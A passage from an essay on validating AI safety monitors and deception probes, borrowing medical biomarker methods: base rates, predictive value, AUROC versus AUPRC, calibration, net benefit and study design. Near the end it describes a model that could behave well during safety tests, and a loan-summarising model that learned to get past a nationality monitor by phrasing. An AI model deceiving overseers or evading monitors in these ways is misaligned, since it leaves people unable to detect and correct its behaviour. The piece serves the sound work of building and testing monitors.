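The way an operator organises the review can create avoidable correlation between the monitor's verdict and the reviewer's. The National Research Council warned that if polygraph examiners see their colleagues' verdicts before giving their own, they will agree more often but will probably be less accurate as a group. A reviewer who sees the monitor's score before reading the transcript could be affected in a similar way. The Council wanted anyone combining tests to validate the combination, using independent sources of information and a sample that represents the people the test is for. It knew of no suitable second test to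 combine with the polygraph, and advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph test only as a reason for detailed investigation.

Another way to combine two checks is to raise an alarm when either one fires. If the checks were independent and each had 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, this would catch nearly every bad transcript but almost double the false alarms, and the predictive value would drop to 0.5%.

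### Reporting error rates or predictive values

Rozenshteyn asked researchers to report sensitivity at a fixed low false positive rate. This measure is practical because it does not change with the mix of bad and harmless cases in the test set, but the rate is hard to choose. Papers on probes often use 1%, which in the running example means 105 false alarms for every catch.

Medical researchers set accuracy targets for a particular disease and use. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Clinical Applications of Blood-Based Proteomics in Cancer*, Bhawal, Oberg and colleagues (2020) say that a test for screening the general population for pancreatic cancer would need a specificity of at least 99% and a sensitivity of at least 60%. They say the specificity must be this high because the disease is rare and false alarms cause distress. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a test that just met this standard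 would raise about 167 false alarms for each cancer it caught. That may be tolerable if an alarm leads to a scan, but hardly if it leads to surgery.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to such fixed minimums. The lowest tolerable specificity depends on the sensitivity and the base rate, so they argue that a minimum chosen without regard to either has no basis in decision theory. This is a fair criticism of using a 1% false positive rate out of habit. It applies less to an operator who derives a maximum false positive rate from the expected base rate and the number of alarms that reviewers can read.

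The predictive value is the direct answer to the reviewer's question, but it holds only for one base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) therefore reports it at a stated base rate of 8%. The benchmark contains 1,000 paired ethical and unethical action sequences. Monitors see only the steps before an agent does anything openly unethical and have to predict whether it will. The paper uses Bayes' rule to calculate each monitor's predictive value from its sensitivity and false positive rate on the benchmark. At the 8% base rate, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a predictive value of 44%.

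They called a monitor informative if it missed at most 25% of unethical sequences and had a predictive value of at least 70%. None of the seven models in their main comparison met both conditions. Gemma3-27B missed 14% but had a predictive value of 35%, while GPT-5.4 had a predictive value of 100% but missed 31%. GPT-5.4 did meet both on the academic scenarios alone.

The 8% comes from the share of malicious requests in collections of real user queries. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a proxy for how often models themselves misbehave, and the results depend heavily on it. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had a predictive value of 89% and a miss rate of 27%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 95, the same as in the running example at a false positive rate of 1%. At a base rate of one in 10,000, its predictive value would be 0.9%.

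A table of several base rates avoids the need to defend a single one. This one assumes a sensitivity of 95%:

| Base rate | PPV at 1% false positives | PPV at 0.1% | PPV at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 49% |

When the base rate falls tenfold, the false positive rate also has to fall about tenfold for an alarm to be as likely to be correct as before.

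Testers can also build a realistic base rate into the test. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect early cancerous changes in images of the oesophagus. The hidden test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with such changes, a far higher proportion of abnormal images than doctors would see in practice. The organisers therefore drew 1,000 resampled test sets, keeping all the normal images and only enough abnormal ones to give a ratio of 100 to 1. They measured the predictive value at a threshold that caught 90% of the abnormal images. Several of the eleven teams' systems separated the two groups well overall, but for most of them the predictive value was low. At that ratio, a system that catches 90% of abnormal images has to keep its false positive rate to 0.9% for half its alarms to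 be true.

### The dispute over precision-recall area

Machine learning researchers often recommend the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for rare events. The curve plots predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall) as the threshold changes, and the area under it is roughly the average precision over all levels of sensitivity.

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) illustrates its claim with a classifier that has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. Its precision is 0.6 on ten positive and ten negative cases, but 0.33 on five positive and fifteen negative cases. Both results fall on the same point of a ROC plot, and Saito and Rehmsmeier think readers are liable to draw the wrong conclusion from such a plot when most cases are negative. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*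 (2026) rejects AUROC for a similar reason, which is that even a small false positive rate can produce many false detections.

The two areas can differ widely. Suppose that, in an extreme version of the running example, 100 harmless transcripts score higher than all the bad ones and the other 999,800 score lower. The AUROC is 0.9999, but the AUPRC is only 0.31, because a reviewer who works down the list from the top reads 100 harmless transcripts before reaching a bad one. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) describes the same problem in simulations with base rates from 1% down to one in a million. AUROC remained a sound measure of overall ranking, but it no longer helped to tell models apart when events were very rare.

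*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows exactly how the two measures differ. Both can be calculated from the false positive rates we get by setting the threshold at each bad transcript's score. The AUROC is one minus the average of these rates. For the AUPRC, we first divide each rate by the share of all transcripts that score above its threshold. We then average the results, multiply by the share of transcripts that are harmless, and subtract from one. In the extreme example, every bad transcript has a false positive rate of 0.0001, which barely affects the AUROC. But only about one transcript in 10,000 scores above the highest-ranked bad one, so the division turns its rate of 0.0001 into an AUPRC penalty of nearly 1.

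Swapping two neighbouring transcripts that are in the wrong order therefore improves the AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves the AUPRC more near the top. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on which errors matter most, not on rarity alone. They recommend AUROC when missed cases are the main worry, as in early cancer screening, and AUPRC when false positives matter much more than missed cases and fairness between groups is not a concern.

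The fairness condition matters because AUPRC can favour groups in which positive cases are more common. In one simulation, McDermott and colleagues used two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made whichever small random change to the ranking most improved overall AUPRC. The ranking improved within the 5% group but got worse within the 1% group. A developer who selects a monitor by AUPRC might end up with one that detects a common kind of misuse well but a rare kind poorly.

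The belief that AUPRC is generally better for rare events seems to have spread without much support. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, defend the ROC curve on different grounds. They simulated the same classifiers with positive cases making up 1%, 10% and 50% of the data. The AUROC stayed the same, while the AUPRC changed greatly, and subtracting or dividing by a random classifier's AUPRC did not correct for this. The same point on a ROC curve could correspond to a precision of 0.87 or 0.39, depending on the share of positive cases. For anyone mainly interested in the highest scores, they suggest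 using the area under only the first part of the ROC curve, for instance up to a false positive rate of 10%. Cunningham and colleagues used a measure of this type for their probes. Van Calster and colleagues reject both this partial area and the AUPRC, because each mixes a judgement about how bad each kind of error is into a measure of ranking, without stating that judgement.

*Resolving power* (2023) notes that estimates of a precision-recall curve are imprecise when the sample is small and positive cases are rare, which is when people tend to recommend the curve.

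Both camps accept the same arithmetic, and for monitors the composition of the test set probably matters more than the choice of area. At a false positive rate of 1%, the running example's monitor has a precision of 99% on a test set where half the transcripts are bad, but only 0.9% in service. If a researcher tested the extreme example's monitor on the 100 bad transcripts and 100 harmless ones drawn at random, there would be a 99% chance that the sample included none of the troublesome harmless transcripts, in which case both areas would be 1. An AUPRC shows how well a monitor would work in service only if the test set has a realistic mix and enough harmless transcripts to include the unusual ones.

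The F1 score, another popular summary, is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity at a single threshold. Flagging everything on a balanced test set gives an F1 of 0.667. Two small models on *PreAct-Bench* average exactly this, which ranks them above GPT-OSS-120B at 0.455. Yet at the 8% base rate, GPT-OSS-120B had a predictive value of 90%, compared with 8% for flagging everything. It is hardly a good monitor, since it missed 62% of the unethical sequences, but an F1 score from balanced data is a poor guide to which model would be more useful.

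### Turning a score into a probability

A probe's score looks like a probability. It is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the transcripts that score 0.3 are bad. Calibration is separate from ranking, which AUROC measures. Van Calster and colleagues show this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women it had an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but doctors would then advise the highest-risk patients against the more extensive surgery they needed.

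A probe trained on equal numbers of bad and harmless transcripts gives probabilities that suit a world where half of all transcripts are bad. Bayes' rule supplies the correction for a new base rate:

new odds = old odds × [π_new/(1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old/(1 − π_old)].

Balanced training data has base-rate odds of 1, so adjusting to the running example means dividing a score's odds by 9,999. A score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, becomes a probability of about 1%. A transcript needs an original score of 0.9999 to have an even chance of being bad. For the logistic probe described earlier, the correction is to subtract 9.21 from the constant b. The weights and the ranking of transcripts do not change, so an operator could get the same alarms by moving the threshold instead.

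The correction assumes that only the proportion of bad transcripts has changed, and that bad and harmless transcripts each have the same distribution of scores in service as in the test. If those distributions differ, the usual remedy is to fit a new logistic regression on cases from the service, with the old score as its only input, which requires labelled bad cases. Van Calster and colleagues mention early advice to have at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller group when assessing a model. At a base rate of one in 10,000, finding that many bad cases in a random sample would mean labelling one to two million transcripts.

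An operator who only needs a yes or no at a fixed threshold can manage without calibrated probabilities. Calibration matters more when reviewers see the score, or when the operator sets the threshold by weighing the harm from missed cases against the harm from false alarms.

### Weighing catches against false alarms

None of the measures so far includes what an error costs. Net benefit does. It counts the true alarms, subtracts the false alarms after multiplying them by a weight, and divides by the number of cases:

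net benefit = (true alarms − w × false alarms) / N.

The weight w is the harm of one false alarm divided by the benefit of one catch. If one catch offsets the harm of 100 false alarms, w is 1/100. Acting on a transcript then makes sense when its probability of being bad is at least 1 in 101, the point where the expected benefit equals the expected harm.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the net benefit in the running example is 95 − 9,999/100, or about −5 catches per million transcripts. The operator would be slightly better off without the monitor, since raising no alarms has a net benefit of zero. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the net benefit rises to 95 − 10 = 85. The table also shows the net benefit if stricter thresholds reduce sensitivity as the bell-curve model predicts.

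| False positive rate | Net benefit per million at 95% sensitivity | Sensitivity on the bell-curve model | Net benefit per million on that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −5 | 95% | −5 |
| 0.1% | 85 | 81% | 71 |
| 0.01% | 94 | 60% | 59 |

On the bell-curve model, 0.1% is the best of these settings. Someone who looked only at predictive value would choose 0.01%, where more than a third of alarms are true, but would miss 21 more bad transcripts than at 0.1%. The ranking depends on how many false alarms one catch is worth. If it were worth 1,000, the 1% setting would be best, with a net benefit of 85, compared with 80 for 0.1% and 60 for 0.01%.

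Agreeing on a weight can be hard. For ADNEX, doctors from different countries gave action thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, and a 40% threshold means accepting 1.5. Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting net benefit over the whole range and comparing it with treating everyone and treating no one. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44 per patient, compared with 0.43 for giving everyone the more extensive operation. A model with a good AUROC can therefore bring only a small practical gain when the simple alternative is already reasonable.

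The National Research Council considered this kind of analysis for polygraph screening and advised against basing policy on it. It saw no scientific way to put staff morale and the chance of catching a spy on one numerical scale, and well-informed people disagreed about their relative importance. It recommended setting out the likely numbers of catches and false alarms and letting decision-makers debate the values. Weighing a missed bioweapons request against thousands of wrongly refused students raises the same difficulty. Still, an operator who sets a threshold has given misses some weight relative to false alarms, even if nobody has written it down. Calculating net benefit for several weights at least shows which thresholds are defensible under each.

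### How many harmless transcripts a claim needs

All these calculations depend on the false positive rate, and solving Gao's sample-size formula for that rate shows how low a rate a test can establish. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n independent harmless transcripts, the upper limit on its true false positive rate p, with 95% confidence, is approximately

p ≤ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero false alarms in 30,000 harmless transcripts therefore shows only that the rate is unlikely to exceed 0.01%. At that rate, half the alarms in the running example would be false, even though every alarm in the test was true. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% would take 300,000 harmless transcripts with no false alarms. If the test produces one false alarm, showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 47,000 harmless transcripts instead of 30,000.

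GPT-5.4 had a perfect predictive value on *PreAct-Bench*, which means it flagged none of the ethical sequences. There were at most 1,000 of these, so its real false positive rate could still be 0.3% or higher. With a sensitivity of 69%, a false positive rate of 0.3% would give a predictive value of 95% at the benchmark's base rate of 8%, but only 2.3% at a base rate of one in 10,000.

Uncertainty about sensitivity affects the predictive value less than uncertainty about the false positive rate does. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 bad test cases, its true sensitivity is probably between 89% and 98%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the predictive value in the running example then ranges only from 8.2% to 9.0%. Extra harmless transcripts therefore narrow the estimate of the predictive value more than extra bad cases do, and they are usually easier to collect.

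The harmless test cases also have to be independent. If a language model wrote the 30,000 harmless transcripts by varying 300 templates, and variants of a template tend to get similar scores, the test may contain little more information than 300 separate cases would. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of about 1% on the false positive rate, and at that rate more than 99% of the alarms in the running example are false.

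## How does medicine take a marker from discovery to use?

Every calculation so far has started from a sensitivity and a false positive rate. Both are measured on a particular set of cases and can be very different among the people who will eventually take the test, so medical researchers evaluate a marker in stages. *Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer* (Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues, 2001) divides the work on a cancer screening test into five phases, ordered roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest. Researchers still use such schemes. For example, *Heuriskance* (Chari, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes five phases for evaluating a new way of finding pancreatic cancer early.

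| Phase | Question for a cancer marker | Counterpart for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploratory comparison | Does anything differ between tumour tissue and other tissue? | Search a model's layers for a direction that separates labelled transcripts |
| 2. Assay on known cases | Can a practical test tell people with diagnosed cancer from people without it? | Score known attacks, model organisms and harmless text |
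| 3. Stored samples | Would the test have been positive before diagnosis, and at what threshold? | Score archived traffic recorded before anyone knew which transcripts were bad |
| 4. Prospective screening | How many cancers and false alarms does the test produce in practice? | Run the monitor on live traffic and investigate its alarms |
| 5. Effect on outcomes | Do fewer people die of the cancer? | Compare the harm that occurs with and without the monitor |

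Most of the probe results described so far belong to the first two phases.

### What each phase leaves open

A phase 1 study may compare thousands of genes or proteins, and some will separate the two groups by chance. Pepe and colleagues recommend concentrating on performance at low false positive rates and confirming the best candidates on new tissue. Without confirmation, the results can be very unstable. *Analyzing biomarker discovery* (Forouzandeh, Rutar and colleagues, 2022) mentions two breast cancer studies that produced sets of 70 and 76 genes with only three in common. It also cites an analysis showing that each study would need at least several thousand patients to guarantee that two such lists share half their genes. Both lists may still be useful, since many genes correlate with the outcome, but neither is *the* set of genes for the disease. The same caution applies to a research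 group that finds a "deception direction" in a model's activations. Phase 1 also has a practical limit, because doctors can't cut tissue out of healthy people to screen them.

Phase 2 tests the marker in something a clinic can easily collect, such as blood. Ideally the researchers choose the lowest acceptable sensitivity and the highest acceptable false positive rate before they look at the data, and the marker has to meet both. They also check what else affects the marker. If smoking raises its level, for instance, smokers may need their own threshold. But everyone with cancer in a phase 2 study already has a diagnosis, so the study can't show that the test would have found the disease earlier. Many markers never get past this phase. In *Cell-Free DNA Methylation as Blood-Based Biomarkers for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma*, Henriksen and Thorlacius-Ussing (2021) reviewed more than a decade of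 work on blood tests that look for chemical tags on DNA, and found none beyond phase 2.

For phase 3, researchers need blood samples from people who were apparently healthy at the time, and records of who later developed cancer. Pepe and colleagues had such samples for PSA, a protein linked to prostate cancer. At a false positive rate of 5%, PSA identified about 80% of cases at the time of diagnosis, 60% two years earlier, and 40% four years earlier. A single sensitivity figure would not show this decline. *Ovarian cancer screening* describes a similar study of 35 promising ovarian cancer markers. None did better than CA125, a protein already in use, which detected 86% of cancers in samples from the six months before diagnosis. All the markers did worse on earlier samples. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to early detection is an alarm before the agent does anything harmful, which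 *PreAct-Bench* measures.

Phase 3 supplies the threshold for phase 4, but it can't show how advanced the tumours would be when the test found them. In phase 4, researchers test people and send those with positive results for a definitive diagnosis. They can usually justify a biopsy only for people who test positive, so nobody knows which of the negative results are wrong. With π for the base rate, s for sensitivity and α for the false positive rate, as before, the study measures two quantities:

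detection rate = πs

false referral rate = (1 − π)α.

Phase 4 gives the predictive value but not the sensitivity. The predictive value follows from dividing the detection rate by the false referral rate, which gives the odds that an alarm is true. In the running example of a million transcripts, if the monitor had a false positive rate of 1%, reviewers who investigated every alarm would find 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. They would find the same 95 true alarms whether the monitor had missed 5 bad transcripts, for a sensitivity of 95%, or 500, for a sensitivity of 16%.

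Phase 4 studies of rare diseases also have to be very large, and Chari and colleagues call low incidence the "Achilles heel" of screening for pancreatic cancer. They propose finding a group at higher risk before using the marker. About 0.12% of Americans over 50 develop the disease within three years. One large study found a rate of 0.62% among people whose blood sugar had newly risen into the diabetic range, and those who score high on a measure combining age, weight change and the speed of the rise have at least double that risk. Suppose a blood test has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%, the minimum that Bhawal and colleagues set for this cancer. Its predictive value would be 7% in the general over-50 population, 27% in the blood-sugar group, and 43% among high scorers if their risk were double that group's. An operator could do something similar by running a strict monitor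 only on accounts that use security tools, although it would then miss anything bad on other accounts.

A test can find cancers early and still not help anyone. The treatment may not work, people may not turn up for follow-up, and the investigations may cost too much or do harm. Some of the tumours it finds would never have caused trouble. Phase 5 therefore compares death rates in people randomly assigned to screening or to no screening. Pepe and colleagues calculate that the trial has to continue until 650 people have died of the cancer to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in deaths from it. Few studies reach this phase, though there are large randomised trials, such as the NHS-Galleri trial of a blood test for many cancers. In 2001, doctors were already using PSA for screening without firm evidence of a net benefit.

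Pepe and colleagues intended the order of the phases to be flexible. A marker may start at phase 2, or researchers may go back to look for a better one after a disappointing phase 4 result. Pepe and colleagues wanted the field to agree on criteria for moving from one phase to the next, partly because stored samples are scarce.

### Analytical validity, clinical validity and clinical utility

Bossuyt, an epidemiologist at the University of Amsterdam, divides the evaluation of a marker into three questions, about its analytical validity, clinical validity and clinical utility.

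Analytical validity is how consistently and accurately a test measures the marker. In *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics*, Füzéry, Levin and colleagues (2013) explain that a laboratory has to check whether repeated measurements of one sample agree, both within a single run and across different days, operators and batches of chemicals. It also has to check whether the average result matches the true amount. Many tests for tumour proteins trap the protein between two antibodies, and an extremely high concentration of the protein can overwhelm the antibodies and give a falsely low reading. In one case, a falsely low reading led to an unnecessary hysterectomy for a 43-year-old woman and delayed the diagnosis and treatment of her cancer.

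Clinical validity is whether the measurement identifies the people who have the disease. Researchers usually express it as sensitivity and specificity against a reference standard. A monitor could have excellent analytical validity and still lack clinical validity. For example, a probe that responds to whether a text is *about* deception might give the same text the same score every time but be useless for finding a model that lies.

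A test has clinical utility if people are better off when doctors use it. A monitor might have good clinical validity as a detector of harmful requests but prevent little harm because it flags only requests the model would have refused anyway. Bossuyt, Feng and colleagues argue in *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers* that researchers can set useful targets for sensitivity and specificity early on by weighing the benefits of catching cases against the harms of false alarms. They say that a marker that meets these targets still needs a study of its effect on patients.

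### The ovarian cancer test of 2002

Doctors find more than 80% of ovarian cancers at a late stage, when about 35% of patients survive for five years. When they find the cancer at stage I, more than 90% survive that long. A blood test for early ovarian cancer would therefore be valuable, and in 2002 researchers seemed to have found one.

Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002) described the test in *Use of proteomic patterns in serum to identify ovarian cancer*. A mass spectrometer, which sorts the proteins in blood by their ratio of mass to electric charge, gave 15,200 values for each sample. The researchers used an algorithm to search these values, rather than starting from a protein they already suspected. It tried many small combinations of values, kept those that best separated 50 women with cancer from 50 without, and recombined them until the separation was perfect. The final pattern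 used five values. Training a probe is similar, with activations in place of proteins.

The researchers then tried the pattern on 116 new samples without telling the laboratory staff which were which. It identified all 50 cancers, including 18 at stage I, and correctly classified 63 of the 66 women without cancer. That is a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 94%.

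In this test set, 43% of the women had cancer, but Petricoin and colleagues put the rate in the population likely to be screened at about 1 in 2,500. Among 2,500 such women, the test would find the one cancer and raise about 114 false alarms, a predictive value of 0.9%. With only 66 controls, the true specificity could have been anywhere from 87% to 99%, and even 99% would give a predictive value of 4%. The researchers acknowledged that general screening would need a predictive value of almost 100%. They suggested that 94% might be acceptable for women at high risk, but the test would reach 94% only in a group where nearly half the women had cancer, far above the rate in any ordinary high-risk clinic. They concluded that the results justified a prospective study in the population, which would have meant going straight from phase 2 to phase 4.

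A later reanalysis found a bigger problem than the low base rate. The group had put its data online, along with data from two later experiments, and Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004) reanalysed all three sets in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*. In the third set, which had 162 cancer samples and 91 normal ones, two values were enough to separate the groups perfectly. Both values lay in a part of the spectrum that contains only instrument noise. One was at a mass-to-charge ratio of 2.79, where there can be no biological difference between the groups. The laboratory had probably processed the cancer and normal samples differently.

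In the original experiment, the algorithm put 16 of the 17 women with benign or inflammatory conditions into a category of their own, and the researchers counted these as correct because the category wasn't cancer. Baggerly and colleagues noticed that these samples looked just like those from the second experiment, in which the researchers had run the same blood on a different type of chip. They concluded that the protocol had probably changed partway through the original experiment, which would mean the algorithm had detected a change of equipment.

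The pattern of five values that separated cancer from normal samples in the second experiment did not separate them in the third, although both experiments used the same type of chip. Matching peaks in the two sets were more than 1% apart, although the method's stated accuracy was 0.1%. The mass scale in all three sets matched the instrument's factory settings, which suggests that nobody had calibrated it.

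Baggerly and colleagues could not rerun the 2002 classifier as published because the online data had been corrected in a way that nobody could reverse. The case against the original result is therefore indirect, though still strong. Other researchers disputed it but did not settle the matter. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) answered one rebuttal in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*. MDedge, a medical news site, reported the opposing view that outsiders should stay in touch with the people who produced the data, because without that contact outsiders might misinterpret it. Baggerly said he would want to see many more studies before sending his mother for such a test.

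This case is useful for monitors because the 2002 study had a held-out test set. Baggerly and colleagues thought its design should have been adequate and said they would probably have supported publication. But a random split puts the same flaw in both halves of the data. If one language model wrote all of a probe's harmful examples and another wrote all the harmless ones, the probe could learn to tell the two models' text apart and would do just as well on the held-out half. A quick check, similar to looking for a pattern in the noise, is to test whether an irrelevant feature such as length or formatting can separate the groups by itself.

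Some of the work on protein patterns did lead to a usable test. The developers of OVA1, another ovarian cancer test, also began with this type of mass spectrometer because they had used it to discover their five proteins. According to Füzéry and colleagues, the developers could not make its measurements precise enough for clinical use, so they switched to antibody tests. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared OVA1 in 2009 for predicting malignancy, which is a narrower use than screening healthy women.

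### Clear cases and healthy controls

Careful laboratory work cannot correct for studying the wrong people. Severe disease is usually easier to detect than mild disease, and very healthy volunteers are easier to rule out than people with some other illness. A study that compares severely ill patients with very healthy volunteers will therefore overestimate both sensitivity and specificity, a problem medical researchers call spectrum bias.

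One of the pancreatic cancer tests that Henriksen and Thorlacius-Ussing reviewed looked for tags on two genes. In a validation study with 39 patients and 95 controls of similar age, it had an AUROC of 0.95. When the researchers then tried it on eight people with chronic pancreatitis, a long-term inflammation of the pancreas, seven tested positive. The sample is tiny, but chronic pancreatitis is a major risk factor for pancreatic cancer, so these are the people a doctor would most want to test. Henriksen and Thorlacius-Ussing's own group tested a different set of genes against harder controls, including 97 patients with chronic pancreatitis and 59 with acute pancreatitis, and got an AUROC of 0.86. The lower figure is arguably more encouraging, because it comes from patients whom doctors struggle to tell apart.

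For a monitor, the equivalents of chronic pancreatitis are texts such as security lectures, crime novels and discussions of lying. Suppose a monitor flags 0.1% of everyday conversations but 20% of harmless conversations about computer security, and that security makes up 1% of harmless traffic. The overall false positive rate is then

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.3%.

A test set of only everyday conversations would give a third of the true false-alarm rate, because it would leave out the small part of the traffic that produces two-thirds of the false alarms. Alfano and colleagues found a real example of such a gap, with false alarms concentrated in partly harmful conversations.

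The bad examples can also be too easy to detect. If a test set contains only blatant attacks, or lies that researchers instructed the model to tell, the sensitivity measured on it may be weak evidence of how well the monitor detects subtle attacks or uninstructed lies.

Controls can also be too hard to distinguish from cases. Pepe and colleagues point out that people without cancer who come from a surgical clinic may have more false positives than the general population, because they are there for something a doctor found suspicious. Similarly, a monitor's false positive rate will be higher on deliberately tricky examples than in use. Such examples are useful for finding weaknesses, but an overall rate that includes them depends on how many the researchers chose.

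### The PRoBE design

Reporting checklists tell researchers what to disclose about a study, but not how to design one. PRoBE, a study design from 2008, was an attempt to fill that gap for the decisive test of a marker's accuracy. The name stands for "prospective specimen collection, retrospective blinded evaluation". It works like this:

1. The researchers define who will take the test and for what purpose. They enrol people from that population and store their samples before anyone knows who has the disease or will develop it. In many other studies, patients' samples come from a hospital and control samples from a blood bank, so the two groups differ in storage, stress and medication. Collecting all the samples in the same way removes those differences. Enrolling from the right population also avoids measuring accuracy in one setting and assuming that it holds in another.
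2. They find out who has the disease, using the same procedure for everyone and without looking at the marker. If doctors investigated mainly the people with high marker levels, they would overlook cases among the rest, and sensitivity would appear too high. This is called verification bias.
3. They choose cases and controls at random from the people they enrolled. Mild cases and unhealthy controls then appear in their natural proportions, which removes spectrum bias.
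4. The laboratory measures the marker without knowing who is a case. Staff can't handle the samples differently or interpret a borderline result in the light of the diagnosis.
5. Any formula that combines several measurements has to be final before the study begins. This prevents overfitting, in which a formula looks accurate because the researchers adjusted it to the same data they used to test it.

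Blinding alone might not have prevented the ovarian test's failure. If a laboratory runs all the cancer samples in one week and the rest in the next, a drift in the instrument will make the two groups differ, even if the staff don't know which samples are which. Baggerly and colleagues therefore also recommend processing samples in random order.

To apply the design to a monitor, an operator would store a random sample of traffic, have reviewers label it without seeing any scores, and only then run a finished probe on it. If reviewers saw only flagged transcripts, every known bad case would be one the monitor had caught, and its sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

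PRoBE also discourages the common practice of choosing controls who match the patients in age, sex and so on, which Pepe and colleagues recommended for early phases. Matched controls no longer represent the population, so it is unclear whose false positive rate they give. Probe datasets often contain matched pairs too, such as an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question. These pairs are good for working out what a probe responds to, but the false positive rate on the honest answers is not an estimate of the rate on real traffic.

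The design requires researchers to set minimum levels of accuracy beforehand, and these depend heavily on the use. For one marker in women with suspicious breast lesions, the investigators were willing to accept a false positive rate of 75% if the marker caught 98% of invasive cancers. All these women currently have a biopsy, so even that rate would spare a quarter of those without invasive cancer the procedure. For ovarian cancer screening in the general population, researchers have argued for a maximum false positive rate of 2%. A monitor used to decide which transcripts can skip an existing human review is closer to the breast cancer case, and one that scans all traffic is closer to the ovarian one.

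Unlike the usual advice on monitors, PRoBE doesn't require a threshold fixed in advance. A threshold from a small study or a different setting may be a poor choice, so researchers can estimate it within the PRoBE study if they include enough people to do so reliably. A monitor operator who did the same would still need fresh data to confirm that the threshold works.

### How far the analogy holds

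In some respects, a monitor is much easier to validate than a blood test. Each laboratory test uses up part of a stored blood sample, and Pepe and colleagues describe collections for rare cancers as particularly precious. Researchers can score a stored transcript with fifty probes without using it up, or rerun the model to see whether the score changes, both at little expense.

Researchers who study language models can also do experiments that would be impossible with patients. Cancer researchers can at best compare a tumour with healthy tissue from the same person, but language model researchers can keep a whole transcript and change one fact. Suppose an agent reports that a test passed when the tool output shows it failed. If researchers edit the output to show that the test passed, the same report becomes true. A probe that detects knowing falsehoods should then give a lower score. If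 it doesn't, it is probably responding to something else.

Monitors are also harder to validate because retraining a model changes its activations, so a probe that worked on one version may not work on the next. The protein that a blood test measures doesn't change in this way. Medicine has a milder form of this problem, in which a test may become outdated during validation but still works. In *Personalized medicine using DNA biomarkers*, Ziegler, Koch and colleagues (2012) warn that researchers may discover better markers before a DNA test is approved. *Group testing can improve the cost-efficiency of prospective-retrospective biomarker studies* raises the same concern about fully prospective studies, which provide the strongest evidence but may take many years.

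When a laboratory changes its protocol, Baggerly and colleagues suggest processing the same samples under the old and new versions and confirming that the classifications agree. An operator can do this with archived transcripts each time the model changes. The check is only partial, because the new model would be reading text that the old one wrote, and its activations might differ when the new model itself misbehaves.

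The shortage of confirmed cases is a more basic problem. PRoBE depends on researchers eventually learning who was ill. Cancer usually becomes apparent, and researchers can look up diagnoses in a registry years later, but a lie in a transcript may never be discovered. In medicine, measuring the marker is often the expensive part, which is why PRoBE measures it only in selected people. For monitors, scoring a million transcripts is cheap, but labelling them is expensive. Some kinds of deception may have no confirmed natural cases at all, so researchers would have to rely on model organisms, as if they were validating a cancer test entirely on tumours grown in a laboratory.

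Finally, users can reword their requests to avoid an alarm, whereas a tumour does not change in response to a screening programme. Training can also push a model towards activations that the monitor doesn't flag, even if nobody intends this. Either may lower the monitor's sensitivity after launch, but the operator would see only fewer alarms, which a real drop in misuse would also produce.

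## How do we know which transcripts are truly deceptive or harmful?

Measuring a detector's sensitivity and false positive rate requires a reference standard, such as a biopsy for cancer. There is no comparable standard for a language model's lies, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that this is the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors.

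The concern here is strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to bring about some outcome. Such a model could recognise a safety test and behave well until it ends, so ordinary testing might not reveal the problem.

### Three ways to mislabel a lie

A false statement may be a trained reflex, closer to an opossum playing dead by instinct than to a poker player bluffing to mislead an opponent. Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. The model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

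A harder case is a model that summarises loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned the concealment or just picked up a habit of phrasing. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation, including what the model believes about it, and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Similarly, if a dog whines to go out when it only wants to play, one could test whether it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical.

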